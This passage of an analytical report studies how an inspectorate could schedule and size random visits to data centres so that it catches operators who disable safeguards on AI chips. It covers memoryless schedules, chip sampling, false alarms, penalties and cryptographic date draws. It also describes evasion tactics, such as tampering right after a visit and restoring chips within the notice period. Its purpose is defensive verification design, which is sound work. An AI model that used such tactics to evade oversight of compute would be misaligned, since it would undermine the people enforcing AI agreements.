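Many violations would need more than one slot, which would give inspectors more chances to catch them. In the earlier illustration, the training run would take 12 to 48 days, depending on the number of chips, plus the time to disable and restore the safeguards.

Take a violation that lasts four weeks in a year of 52 weeks, with an average of four visits. Three random schedules give the inspectorate different chances of catching it:

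| Schedule | Operator cannot see visits | Operator waits for a visit to end |
|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks, starting in a random week | 31 percent | 0 |
| Four different weeks drawn at random | 28 percent | Lower, and 0 after the fourth visit |
| Each week with a probability of 1 in 13 | 27 percent | 27 percent |

Against an operator who cannot see the visits, the regular schedule does best because two visits never fall within the same violation. No schedule with four visits could have more than a 31 percent chance of catching an operator who picked one of the year's 13 four-week blocks at random. But an operator who sees the inspectors leave knows that the next 12 weeks will be free of inspections. The memoryless schedule is only four percentage points less likely to catch an operator who cannot see the visits, and it is the only one of the three that remains effective against an operator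 who watches.

Studies of attacks of limited length in other settings have found similar results. In *Patrolling Games* (2011), Alpern, Morton and Papadaki model a guard who moves between the sites of a network while an attacker picks a site and a time. The attack takes *m* consecutive time units and succeeds unless the guard visits the site during that time. If the guard can make a round trip that visits each of *n* sites once, starting the round at a random point catches the attack with probability *m*/*n*, as long as *m* is no larger than *n*.

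This model adds travel between sites. An inspectorate with one team and ten data centres has to decide when to inspect and where to go next. If the team spends a week at each site, a random round would catch a three-week violation with a probability of 30 percent. The basic model assumes that the attacker cannot see the guard, but the manager of a data centre would see the team leave. If the team always took the same round, the site would then have nine weeks without a visit. The team would therefore have to choose its next site at random as well, and sometimes return to the one it had just left.

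*FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, is a game about computer security in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a computer or a secret key. Either side can take control at any time, but each move reduces its score, and neither learns who is in control until it moves. If the attacker learns nothing about the defender's timing, the defender does well with regularly spaced moves that start at a random time. If the attacker finds out when the defender last moved, regular moves work poorly because the attacker can take over right after one and keep control until the next. With a memoryless schedule, the attacker can't use the time of the last move to predict the next one.

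FlipIt has no penalty for being caught. The defender's move only ends the attacker's control, which is closer to reinstalling a chip's firmware than to inspecting it. The game supports the case for memoryless timing, but it can't be used to estimate how many visits would deter an operator. It also suggests that randomly timed visits could interrupt tampering that inspectors fail to recognise, provided they reset every safeguard at each visit and the reset reaches whatever the operator altered.

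### What an inspection shows about the past

Economists' conclusions about predictable inspections appear to conflict. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that regular, predictable inspections are best for some tasks and random ones for others. This result depends on what inspectors can learn about the past, so it could mislead someone designing chip inspections.

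In their model, an employer hires someone for a long project, and the worker secretly works or shirks at each moment. The project ends publicly in either a breakthrough, which only work can produce, or a breakdown, which only shirking can produce. The employer pays for each inspection and fires a worker who fails one. The employer looks for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working until the project ends.

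In the main version of the model, shirking is a lasting violation that later inspections can detect. Shirking leaves evidence at a certain rate, the evidence never disappears, and inspectors find it if it exists. In the simplest case, a single moment of shirking is enough to fail every later inspection.

The best schedule then depends on whether work does more to speed up a breakthrough or to prevent a breakdown. A worker who shirks on a task such as guarding a nuclear plant makes a breakdown more likely, and so expects the job to end sooner. An inspection far in the future does little to deter this worker, because the job may be over by then. Random inspections work better because one could always come tomorrow. A worker who shirks on a research project mainly delays the breakthrough, and so expects the job to last longer. A fixed inspection some way ahead is therefore still a strong deterrent,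 and regular dates cost the least.

Ball and Knoepfle's formulas imply that random inspections would cost about 24 percent less than the best regular schedule, given the numbers in their breakdown example.

The recommendation of regular dates does not apply to reversible tampering, because an operator who knows the date can remove the evidence. One of the random schedules has the same weakness. Ball and Knoepfle find that if shirking does not always leave evidence, it can be best to leave a fixed period without inspections after each visit and randomize only after that. A worker who has just passed an inspection has had little time to leave new evidence, so another inspection straight afterwards would probably be wasted. An operator who can restore its chips would use that fixed period to tamper.

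In an extension of the model that is closer to the chip problem, the worker can recover from past shirking because evidence of it disappears at a certain rate during work. If recovery is fast enough, the worker can shirk most of the time and work just before an inspection, which Ball and Knoepfle compare to cramming for an exam. They prove that the best schedule is then memoryless, whichever of the two tasks the worker has. When work affects breakthroughs and breakdowns equally, "fast enough" means that evidence disappears during work at least as quickly as it builds up during shirking.

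Chips do not fit this condition neatly. A competent inspector could recognise a disabled safeguard as soon as the operator had disabled it, but restoring thousands of chips by hand might take days. The proof does not cover evidence that appears so quickly and takes so long to remove. Evidence in the model also fades by chance, whereas an operator can restore its chips on a schedule, so knowing the inspection date helps it even more.

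Edward Lazear's 2006 model, which Ball and Knoepfle describe, better fits tampering that an operator can reverse quickly. In this model, monitoring shows only what the person is doing at the time. The cheapest way to enforce good behaviour is to spread monitoring randomly and evenly over all the times when the employer wants good behaviour, as in the slot game.

The distinction between breakthroughs and breakdowns may still matter for tampering that leaves a trace. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service might expose an operator at any time while it is tampering, much as a breakdown exposes a worker who shirks. An operator that expects to be exposed soon would give little weight to an inspection a year away. By analogy with the model, random dates could then be better even for lasting violations, although Avenhaus and Krieger's results show that inspections on announced dates would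 still find them.

Announced inspections can work against reversible tampering only if they come so often that the operator has no time to use the tampered chips between visits. In the earlier illustration, the operator needed four days to disable the safeguards and four to restore them. Visits every eight days, or about 46 a year, would leave it no working time, even if it knew every date. If visits were less frequent, it could save its training run before each one and resume it afterwards. The operator could also shorten both steps by tampering with fewer chips, and the inspectorate would then have to visit even more often.

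## Drawing the dates and choosing how many visits and chips to check

Few inspectorates would have the resources to visit a site every eight days, and one that visits less often will miss some tampering. How much it misses depends on how it draws its dates, how often it visits and how many chips it checks each time.

### Five ways to schedule twelve visits

Suppose an inspectorate can pay for an average of 12 visits a year to one data centre, and the operator needs 10 days of exposure time for its forbidden work. Both numbers are invented. Suppose also that effective notice is shorter than the restoration time and any visit during the 10 days finds the tampering. The table compares five schedules.

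| Schedule | Chance of catching an operator who cannot see visits | Chance of catching an operator who watches and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Dates published in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Every 30 days, from a secret starting date | 33 percent | 0 once the operator knows the pattern |
| One random day in each 30-day month | 31 to 33 percent | 0 after a visit in the first 20 days of a month |
| Twelve random days a year, drawn independently | 28 percent | Varies, and 0 after the twelfth visit |
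| Each day with a probability of 12 in 365 | 28 percent | 28 percent |

Evenly spaced visits with a secret start date work well at first because the violation takes up a third of each 30-day cycle. But even an operator who doesn't know the spacing can guess it after two or three visits.

Inspecting on one random day a month spreads the work evenly, but after each visit the operator knows it is safe until the next month begins. In a 30-day month, a visit on or before the 20th leaves at least 10 safe days. This happens in two months out of three on average, so an operator willing to wait three months has a 96 percent chance of getting such a gap.

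The memoryless schedule in the last row catches slightly fewer uninformed operators because its visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The inspectorate would need about 15 visits a year instead of 12 to get back to 33 percent, but the schedule works just as well against an operator who watches.

### What operators learn by counting visits

If an inspector independently draws twelve days for visits in a year, an operator who knows the total can count the visits and will know after the twelfth that no more are coming that year. On average, the twelfth visit comes 28 days before the end of the year. In 72 percent of years, it leaves at least 10 days in which the operator can tamper without risking an inspection.

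A quota also reveals information to the operator before it runs out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows this in an extension of Dresher's game where the operator sees every visit and can break the rules several times, with a different reward each time.

Von Stengel's formulas show how the operator learns more about future visits as the year goes on. Take a year of 12 months with four visits, an operator who wants to tamper in one month, and the payoffs used earlier (1 for undetected tampering, −1 for being caught and 0 for complying). The inspectorate should visit in the first month with a probability of 29 percent. The best probability for the second month is then 24 percent if there was a visit in the first and 31 percent if there wasn't, so the operator can adjust its plans after every month. Its average payoff is 0.42, compared with 0.33 if the inspectorate visited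 each month with an independent probability of one third.

Von Stengel shows that the inspectorate's best probabilities do not depend on how many violations have already succeeded or on what the next one is worth, so it does not need to know what it has missed. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspectorate commits to its random schedule in advance, the operator complies for as long as visits remain, but with a quota this would only postpone reversible tampering until after the last visit.

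Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an operator will know the number of visits after the first year unless that number is random, so keeping a fixed quota secret works for about a year. The memoryless schedule makes the number random, so an average of 12 visits a year means between 7 and 18 in about nine years out of ten.

An operator may insist on a cap on yearly visits, and a cap well above the average does little harm. With an average of 12 visits and a cap of 20, the inspectorate would reach the cap in about one year in 50. The inspectorate also needs a budget, which is easier to plan if one team covers many sites. Ten sites averaging 12 visits each would need between about 100 and 140 visits in total in most years, although nobody could predict how many each site would get.

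A small team can come close to a memoryless schedule. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a planning problem with five inspectors, in which each site should receive a one-day inspection every five days on average. The software rejects any plan if the gaps between visits fail a statistical test for the distribution that memoryless visits would produce. The test covers only the lengths of the gaps, so a planner should also check that short and long gaps do not occur in a recognisable order.

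Even a memoryless schedule can lose its effect if the operator doubts that the inspectorate is keeping to it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can carry out audits at the normal rate. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector lacks the capacity. After long enough without an audit, a firm willing to cheat does so, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

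To take an invented example of how quickly this could happen, suppose the operator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectorate can manage only two visits a year instead of the promised 12. After 90 days without a visit, it should put that chance at 57 percent. Yet an inspectorate that really averaged 12 visits a year would leave a gap this long every year or two. In Lukyanov's model, an audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process. An inspectorate could therefore promise a visit whenever 90 days have passed without one. The operator could prepare for that visit, but the promise would not make any earlier day safer for tampering.

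### Dates that neither side can foresee or rig

An inspectorate can publish its rule for drawing dates as long as it keeps the dates secret. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes strategies from security research in which the defender must act at random and announce its policy in order to steer the attacker's choices.

For a memoryless schedule averaging 12 visits a year, the inspectorate can draw the gap before its next visit by picking a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and waiting −30.4 × ln(*u*) days. If *u* is 0.5, it waits 21 days, and if *u* is 0.1, it waits 70. The draw has to include weekends and public holidays, because an inspectorate that never worked between 24 December and 2 January would give every operator the 10 safe days it needs for tampering.

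The operator may suspect that the inspectorate picks its dates to see a secret project at a revealing moment. The inspectorate's own superiors may worry that somebody has bribed an official to avoid certain weeks. Both would want proof that the dates were drawn at random, but nobody can show them the list in advance because the dates must stay secret.

Standard cryptographic tools offer a way to do this, though no one has tried it on chip inspections. Before the year begins, the inspectorate picks a long random number and gives the operator a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but it would expose any later change. The operator then supplies its own random number. A published formula combines the two numbers with each calendar date to produce a value between 0 and 1, and inspectors visit on every date whose value is below 12/365. At the end of the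 year, the inspectorate reveals its number so the operator can check that inspectors came on every drawn date and no others.

Neither side can steer the result, because the inspectorate fixes its number before it sees the operator's, and the operator chooses without knowing the inspectorate's. But anyone who steals the secret number can calculate every date in the year. To prevent this, the formula could also include a value that nobody knows in advance, such as the output of a public service that publishes random numbers daily. The inspectors would then learn of a visit only when the day's number came out, and they would have to be ready to leave at once. If they needed two days to travel, the draw would have to take place two days ahead, and a leak could give the operator two days' notice.

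Visits prompted by a tip-off would need separate rules. They would fall on dates the formula had not drawn, so the operator could eventually tell which visits had followed a tip-off.

### How often to visit

Three quantities determine the chance of catching an operator under a memoryless schedule: the visit rate *v*, the per-visit detection probability *p* and the exposure time *L*. The chance of detection is

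1 − exp(−*v* · *p* · *L*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The product *v* · *p* · *L* is the average number of visits that would both fall within the exposure time and find the tampering. When visits are memoryless, the probability that no such visit occurs is exp(−*v* · *p* · *L*).

With 12 visits a year, perfect inspections and 10 days of exposure, this gives the 28 percent in the table. If each visit has an 80 percent chance of finding the tampering, the figure falls to 23 percent. Each extra visit raises the chance of detection by less than the one before. The inspectorate would need about 25 perfect visits a year for a 50 percent chance, and 84 for a 90 percent chance.

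The exposure time counts all the days on which an inspector could find tampered chips, whether or not they are consecutive. Splitting the work into several short episodes would increase an operator's exposure time, because the operator would have to disable and restore the safeguards each time.

Boyer and colleagues, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, made a similar calculation for the enrichment plant described earlier, where undeclared cylinders would be present for 19 days. They assumed that the operator would avoid undeclared work during the annual inventory, when it knew that inspectors would be there for 14 days. This left 351 days on which it might cheat. If a random inspection on any of the 19 days is certain to find the cylinders, then *r* inspections have a probability of

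1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*

of finding them at least once. The IAEA's goal for this kind of uranium was a 50 percent chance of detection within a year. Twelve inspections give 48.7 percent and 13 give 51.5 percent, so the plant needs 13.

Thirteen inspections would not have been a large burden. According to Boyer and colleagues, IAEA inspectors were already visiting such plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year, though they had no means of detecting this kind of production. But that figure of 13 assumes perfect inspections. If inspectors had an 80 percent chance of noticing the cylinders on each visit, the plant would need 16 visits. Raising the overall chance of detection to 90 percent would take 42 visits, even with perfect inspections.

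Boyer and colleagues add that if the operator used less of its capacity for undeclared work, the work would take longer, so fewer inspections would be enough. If it used half as much, the cylinders would be there for 37 days, and seven inspections would reach the goal.

An operator of AI chips faces the same trade-off. Twelve perfect visits a year would have about a 33 percent chance of catching the 12-day training run on 10,000 chips described earlier, and a 79 percent chance of catching the 48-day run on 2,400 chips. These figures ignore the time needed to disable and restore the chips. The 79 percent figure holds only if effective notice is shorter than the 24 hours technicians need to restore 2,400 chips.

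An inspectorate can also raise the chance of detection by making evidence last longer. Boyer and colleagues propose that operators declare their uranium cylinders daily and keep them on site for an agreed time. To catch a falsely declared cylinder about half the time, they pair 6, 10, 14 or 18 inspections a year with holding times of 32, 20, 14 or 11 days respectively, so doubling the holding time roughly halves the number of visits needed. They think 10 to 14 visits a year would suit both sides.

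### How many chips to check

The per-visit detection probability depends partly on how many chips the inspectors examine. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a site are still tampered with, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The exact probability is slightly higher, because inspectors do not check the same chip twice.

Suppose the 10,000 tampered chips from the earlier illustration are among 100,000 at a site, and the operator's technicians can restore 100 an hour. The table shows how advance notice affects the sample, assuming inspectors recognise every tampered chip they examine.

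| Effective notice | Chips still tampered with | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7,600 | 99 percent | 30 |
| 48 hours | 5,200 | 96 percent | 44 |
| 72 hours | 2,800 | 82 percent | 82 |
| 96 hours | 400 | 21 percent | 573 |
| 99 hours | 100 | 6 percent | 2,276 |
| 100 hours | 0 | 0 | No sample is large enough |

A sample of 60 chips is more than enough if inspectors arrive within a day or two, but each further day of notice makes sampling much more expensive. If inspectors visit 12 times a year and a violation lasts 10 days, the overall chance of detecting it would be 28 percent with 24 hours' notice but only 7 percent with 96 hours' notice. Shortening the notice would therefore probably cost less than enlarging the sample.

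Shavit also arrives at a sample of 60 for an operator with 100,000 chips, but for a whole year. Those checks give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. So few are enough because the chips' logs keep the evidence after the run ends. Against reversible tampering, inspectors need an adequate sample on every visit, since they can't use a sample taken in March to tell whether chips were tampered with in April. Twelve visits a year with 60 checks each make 720 checks. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, especially if the chips are brought to a central site, so the checking itself would not need a large staff.

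The inspectors should draw individual chips from all over the site, because an operator would probably tamper with whole racks. Opening one rack of 72 chips and examining all of them would be quicker, but if 7,600 chips in complete racks were still altered, a randomly chosen rack would have less than an 8 percent chance of being an altered one. Sixty chips from 60 different racks would have a 99 percent chance of including an altered chip.

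Inspectors may also want to concentrate on the chips or sites they find most suspicious. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* cites a 2009 analysis by William Press. He found that choosing people uniformly at random works better for finding rare wrongdoers in a crowd than some methods that favour suspicious people, because those methods check the same people repeatedly. Inspectors might have the same problem if they kept returning to a data centre's newest racks. They could reserve part of the sample for the chips or sites they suspect and draw the rest uniformly at random.

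Sampling can also take place before chips reach an operator. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose extensive testing of about one in every 1,000 finished devices at the factory. If every device has the same independent chance of selection, this would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but a chance of under 10 percent if there were only 100. The tests would then have to recognise the selected device as compromised. These figures apply to permanent flaws present when a device leaves the factory, so they cannot be used to estimate the chance of catching an operator who alters good chips later and restores them before a visit.

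### Many small visits or a few large ones

An inspectorate that can make a fixed number of chip checks a year has to decide how to divide them between visits. Avenhaus and Krieger studied this question for a German store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 sealed casks. They assumed that the operator breaks one seal and can see inspectors come and go, and that the annual inventory is certain to find the broken seal. The expected detection time is then 2.25 quarters, or about 205 days, whether inspectors check 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits.

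The two plans are equally good because only one seal is broken, so the chance of finding it is proportional to the number of seals checked. The expected detection time in the formula from the previous section then becomes one year divided by 1 + *S*/100, where *S* is the total number of seals checked during the year, however the inspectorate divides them among visits.

Fewer visits mean less work in total in a variant where the operator decides in advance when to start tampering and inspectors can come only at the end of a quarter. For an expected detection time of two quarters, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that inspectors would have to check 84 seals in a single visit, 50 in each of two visits or 46 in each of three. But each seal takes about five minutes to check, and a one-day visit may leave only two to three hours for this, so 84 seals would not fit into a day.

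For chips, more visits with fewer checks each work better, because an operator training a large model has to tamper with thousands of chips. When 7,600 of 100,000 chips are altered, the first 30 checks already have a 91 percent chance of finding one, and the next 30 add only 8 percentage points, so the inspectorate would do better to save those for another day. Twelve visits with 60 checks each have a 28 percent chance of catching the 10-day violation, compared with 45 percent for 24 visits with 30 checks each. The total number of checks is the same, but the inspectorate would have to pay for twice as many journeys. If only 400 chips are still altered, splitting the checks makes almost no difference, as with the single broken seal.

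### False alarms and imperfect tests

These figures assume that the test is right about every chip. If inspectors recognised a tampered chip only half the time, the effect would be the same as halving the number of tampered chips. If 7,600 tampered chips were actually left, a sample of 60 would still have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one, but with 400 left, the chance would fall from 21 to 11 percent.

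A larger sample makes up for such errors only if they are independent. If the operator has found a kind of tampering that the test cannot detect, every chip will pass, no matter how many the inspectors examine or how often they visit. Using different kinds of tests reduces this risk. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the probabilities of missing a violation multiply when two checks are independent. For example, if a physical examination misses 40 percent of violations and an analysis of the power supply misses 30 percent, the two together would miss 12 percent.

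Tests can also raise false alarms. In a later study, Avenhaus and Krieger added these to a game with two visits between annual inventories. A false alarm leaves both sides worse off, and inspections continue once they have cleared it up. The best dates shift by an amount that depends on the probability of a false alarm and on how much one harms the operator compared with what it could gain by cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger expect the shift to be very small and conclude that it "may be ignored" for planning purposes.

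This advice is reasonable for dates, but it does not apply to the number of chips. The false-alarm probability in their model is fixed for each visit, whereas in a data centre it grows with the number of chips checked. Suppose one sound chip in 1,000 looks altered. A sample of 60 would then produce a false alarm on about 6 percent of visits, and an honest operator with 12 visits a year would face at least one false alarm in about half of years. If the inspectorate tried to make up for 96 hours' notice by checking 573 chips, it would have a false alarm on 44 percent of visits.

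Inspectors can reduce false alarms by drawing a second random sample of 60 before they leave and raising the alarm only if it also contains a suspicious chip. An honest operator would then face a false alarm in about 4 percent of years. The inspectors would raise the alarm 98 percent of the time if 7,600 chips were still altered, almost as often as with one sample, but only 5 percent of the time if 400 were. After long notice, when few altered chips may remain, it would therefore be better to send the first suspicious chip to a laboratory.

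The second sample also relies on faults occurring independently across chips. One faulty update could make thousands of chips look altered at the same time when no one had tampered with them, and both samples would then include many of these chips. Inspectors would need records from before they arrived to find out what had changed the chips.

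## Making the risk large enough to deter

Even if inspections are likely to catch tampering, an operator may still think the risk is worth taking. Research on verifying AI agreements offers little guidance on how to deter such an operator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, treats detection as the endpoint and doesn't specify what response would deter a violation. Baker and colleagues list enforcement among the broader challenges that technical verification doesn't solve.

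Suppose an operator gains *V* from tampering if nobody finds out, and loses *B* if inspectors catch it first. The loss is measured against what the operator would have had by complying, so it includes fines, confiscated chips, lost customers and lost future profits. If *P* is the chance of being caught, tampering is a bad bet when *P* · *B* is greater than (1 − *P*) · *V*, which means that

*P* > *V*/(*V* + *B*).

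A 50 percent chance of detection deters an operator only if it would lose more than it could gain. If the gain is half the loss, anything above 33 percent is enough, but if the gain is three times the loss, the chance has to exceed 75 percent. The IAEA's goal of a 50 percent chance of detection for low-enriched uranium would not deter a state that valued the uranium more than it feared the consequences.

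This calculation assumes that the operator weighs average gains against average losses. A smaller risk might deter a manager who could go to prison, while a government that thinks its survival is at stake might accept a larger one.

### When tampering pays by the day

Some tampering brings in a steady income. For example, an operator might switch off a safeguard to rent its chips to customers whose work the safeguard would block. Let *g* be the gain per day, *v* the average number of visits per day and *p* the per-visit detection probability. Under a memoryless schedule, each day of tampering earns *g* and carries a *v* · *p* chance of losing *B*, so the operator is deterred if

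*v* · *p* · *B* > *g*.

This condition does not depend on the length of the violation. If the operator plans to tamper for *L* days and stops when caught, its expected gain is *g*/(*vp*) multiplied by the chance of being caught within *L* days. Its expected loss is *B* multiplied by the same chance. Tampering for a shorter time reduces both in proportion. Splitting the violation into short spells leaves the operator worse off, because every extra spell adds to the exposure time.

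Suppose each visit has an 80 percent chance of finding the tampering. If an operator that is caught loses as much as it gains from 200 days of tampering, about 2.3 visits a year are enough to deter it. If it loses only 20 days' worth of gains, the inspectorate needs about 23 visits a year.

At 2.3 visits a year, inspectors would have only a 14 percent chance of catching a 30-day violation. The violation would still not be worth trying, because the operator would be risking 200 days of gain to earn at most 30.

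### When the gain comes only at the end

A training run is different, because a model that is half trained may be worth very little. If the operator needs *D* days of illicit computing before it gains anything, its chance of finishing undetected is exp(−*v* · *p* · *D*). Putting this into the first formula gives the deterrence condition

*v* · *p* · *D* > ln(1 + *V*/*B*).

The table shows how many visits a year this requires if each has an 80 percent chance of finding the tampering. The figures leave out the time needed to disable and restore the chips.

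| Gain compared with loss | Chance of detection needed | Visits a year for a 60-day run | Visits a year for a 12-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33 percent | 3.1 | 15 |
| Equal | 50 percent | 5.3 | 26 |
| 10 times as large | 91 percent | 18 | 91 |
| 100 times as large | 99 percent | 35 | 175 |

Because of the logarithm, the inspectorate can deter much more valuable violations with only a few times as many visits. But a run that takes a fifth of the time needs five times as many visits. An operator with many chips can finish a run sooner, so it is much harder to deter than one with few, unless it takes too long to restore the chips.

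Only the days that require tampering count towards *D*. If an operator could do the first half of a 60-day run legally and had to switch off the safeguards only for the second half, the inspectorate would need 10.5 visits a year instead of 5.3 to deter a gain equal to the loss. It would also need 10.5 visits to deter an operator that has already tampered for 30 days without being caught, because only 30 days of risk remain. For instance, if the inspectorate increased its visits partway through a run, the operator might still finish a run that it would not have started at the new rate.

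*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches the same condition in a model of two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Either can secretly resume, and monitoring produces findings at a constant average rate, like successful visits under a memoryless schedule. Here *D* is the time the other country has to respond before it loses its position. If it resumes its own development in time, the race restarts, and the cheater's penalty is losing the benefits of the pause.

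In Gan's main example, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 0.7 more than complying, and one that fails is worth 1.5 less. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. With a response time of 12 months and visits that succeed 80 percent of the time, reaching that chance would take about one visit every two years. Gan invented these payoffs, and such a low rate depends on the long response time and on a loss about twice the gain.

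In the same example, monitoring that is enough to deter a country from cheating would still let it succeed 68 percent of the time if it cheated anyway. An inspectorate would need six times as much monitoring to reduce this to 10 percent. It might want to do so if it suspected that the other side had misjudged the odds or did not care about them.

A visit rate that deters at first may also become too low. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The response time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and the monitoring needed to deter roughly doubles. An inspectorate for governed chips would have the same problem whenever an operator installed more or faster chips, because *D* would shrink.

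### How large the penalty must be

Avenhaus and Krieger calculated how large a penalty has to be to deter a lasting violation. In their model, the operator gains in proportion to the time before detection and incurs a penalty when inspectors find the violation, by the end of the year at the latest. With one perfect visit between annual inspections, an operator who can watch for the visit and wait before violating complies if the penalty exceeds the gain from half a year of undetected violation.

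If the operator has to choose its starting date in advance, a fixed inspection date in midyear still requires a ratio of more than 1/2. Choosing the inspection date at random lowers the threshold to 1/*e*, or about 134 days of gain. Unpredictable dates can therefore make up for a weaker penalty, but only if the operator can't see the visit before deciding.

A larger penalty lets the inspectorate choose from a wider range of dates. If the penalty equals 60 percent of a year's gain, Avenhaus and Krieger's formula implies that a single announced visit on any date from 26 May to 7 August would deter the operator. The inspectorate needs to use the exact optimal dates only when the penalty is barely large enough to deter.

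These thresholds equal the expected detection times given earlier, and the condition for steady gains has the same form. The penalty has to exceed what the operator would gain, on average, before a visit caught the violation. With four visits a year that each find 80 percent of violations, the penalty for a lasting violation has to exceed 87 days of gain. For reversible tampering, it has to exceed 114 days of gain, because four such visits on a memoryless schedule would take that long, on average, to catch an operator who kept tampering. If the four visits were announced, no penalty would be large enough to deter reversible tampering, because the operator could undo it before each visit.

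The critical-time games described earlier resemble reversible tampering more closely. In one with a single visit and three possible dates, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the operator complies if the penalty is more than twice the gain. The formula *V*/(*V* + *B*) gives the same threshold. When the penalty *B* is twice the gain *V*, the formula equals one third, which is the chance of a visit in time.

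Gains and losses are hard to estimate in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger measured success by detection time in most of their work because practitioners had not estimated what states would gain or lose from cheating. An inspectorate for chips could instead start with the number of visits it can afford and calculate which operators they would deter. For example, 12 visits a year, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting tampering, would deter steady tampering if the operator would lose more from being caught than it gained from 38 days of tampering. They would deter a 60-day run if the run was worth less than about 3.8 times the loss from being caught. Officials could then ask whether any operator was likely to fall outside those limits, which is easier than estimating each operator's exact payoff.

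### Why the inspectorate should publish its odds

Both conditions assume that the operator believes the inspectorate will keep to the visit rate. It may have reason to doubt this, because inspecting an operator who complies looks like a waste of money. If the inspectorate decides case by case whether a visit is worthwhile, it will be tempted to skip some, and the operator will expect this.

A small game with invented payoffs shows the result. In each time slot, the operator gains 1 from undetected tampering and loses 1 if caught. The inspectorate loses 10 from undetected tampering, 6 from tampering it detects, and 1 from visiting an operator who has complied. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the inspectorate visits in half the slots and the operator tampers in one slot in five. At those rates, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, and the inspectorate loses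 an average of 2 per slot.

Doubling the penalty does not make the operator tamper less. The inspectorate now needs to visit in only a third of the slots to keep the operator indifferent, but the operator still tampers in one slot out of five, because that rate depends on the inspectorate's payoffs. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out that harsher criminal penalties likewise change how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes, as Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) recount in *Inspection and crime prevention*. In their basic game, larger fines do reduce violations, because the inspector keeps the fines and so has more reason to inspect.

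Now suppose the inspectorate announces that it will visit in 51 percent of slots, drawn at random, and the operator knows that it will keep to this rate. Tampering then loses the operator slightly more than it gains on average, so the operator complies in every slot. The inspectorate loses only 0.51 per slot, all of it from visits. With the doubled penalty, it could announce a rate of 34 percent and lose even less, so harsher penalties do reduce visits when the inspectorate can bind itself to a rate.

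Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, based this idea on the fact that the inspector can announce its probabilities in advance, but the other party can't openly threaten to break rules it has already promised to follow. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether to inspect, with a probability that the operator can verify. The inspector can publish this probability without revealing when inspections will happen.

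The inspectorate's promise to inspect at random has to be checkable, because a month without a visit could mean that the random draw didn't call for one or that the inspectorate skipped it. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study this problem in *Relational Enforcement* for a regulator that deals with a firm over a long period. They find that random inspections take fewer resources than predictable ones only if the regulator can commit to them, because the firm would never notice when the regulator put one off.

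If the regulator in Wagner and Knoepfle's model can't commit to an inspection policy, the best it can do is inspect on predictable dates and rely on the firm to notice any missed inspection. Predictable dates work in the model because compliance changes only at random moments, so a firm that has fallen out of compliance can't be sure of recovering before the next visit. An operator that can restore its chips on schedule doesn't face that uncertainty. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest ways to make commitment possible, such as having separate bodies plan and carry out the inspections, or drawing a sample from a large pool of firms and publishing the inspection records. The cryptographic draw described earlier would make commitment possible with a single operator.

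A binding rule limits the inspectorate's freedom. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares committing to a rule with waiting to see how much non-compliance there is and then adjusting enforcement effort. Waiting can be useful if enforcement can still repair the harm, but it is less useful against reversible tampering, which may leave nothing to see. The inspectorate can still keep some freedom by publishing a minimum visit rate and adding visits when it receives a tip-off, because extra visits only raise the operator's risk.

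An inspectorate that can't make enough visits to deter tampering at every site may deter more companies by concentrating its visits on some sites. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout et al., 2010) shows that crackdowns can be the best way for police to minimise crime, even if potential offenders know the true odds. The same could apply to chip inspections. Suppose ten companies have one site each, deterring tampering takes 5.3 visits a year to a site, and the inspectorate can make 30 visits a year in total. Three visits to each site would deter nobody. If the inspectorate instead chose five sites by lot, announced which ones, and visited each six times, it would deter five companies. This would fail if one operator owned all ten sites, because it could tamper at the other five.

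### How large the fines should be

A larger penalty lets the inspectorate deter tampering with fewer visits. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that fines should therefore be as high as possible, since raising a fine is cheaper than catching more offenders. But in 1990, Arun Malik showed that a higher fine can lead offenders to spend more on avoiding detection, and that the best fine may then be below the maximum.

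*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) models a regulator that chooses the fine, how often to inspect and whether to announce inspections, and a firm that decides how much to spend on avoiding detection. In this model, the best fine is always the maximum when inspections come as a surprise, but a lower fine may be better when they are announced.

This suggests that high fines and surprise visits work well together for governed chips. If visits were announced, a higher fine would mainly give the operator a reason to hire more technicians and rehearse restoring the chips, but a surprise visit would leave those technicians less time to do it. However, the model does not cover restoration times, and an operator facing surprise visits could spend its money on getting a warning.

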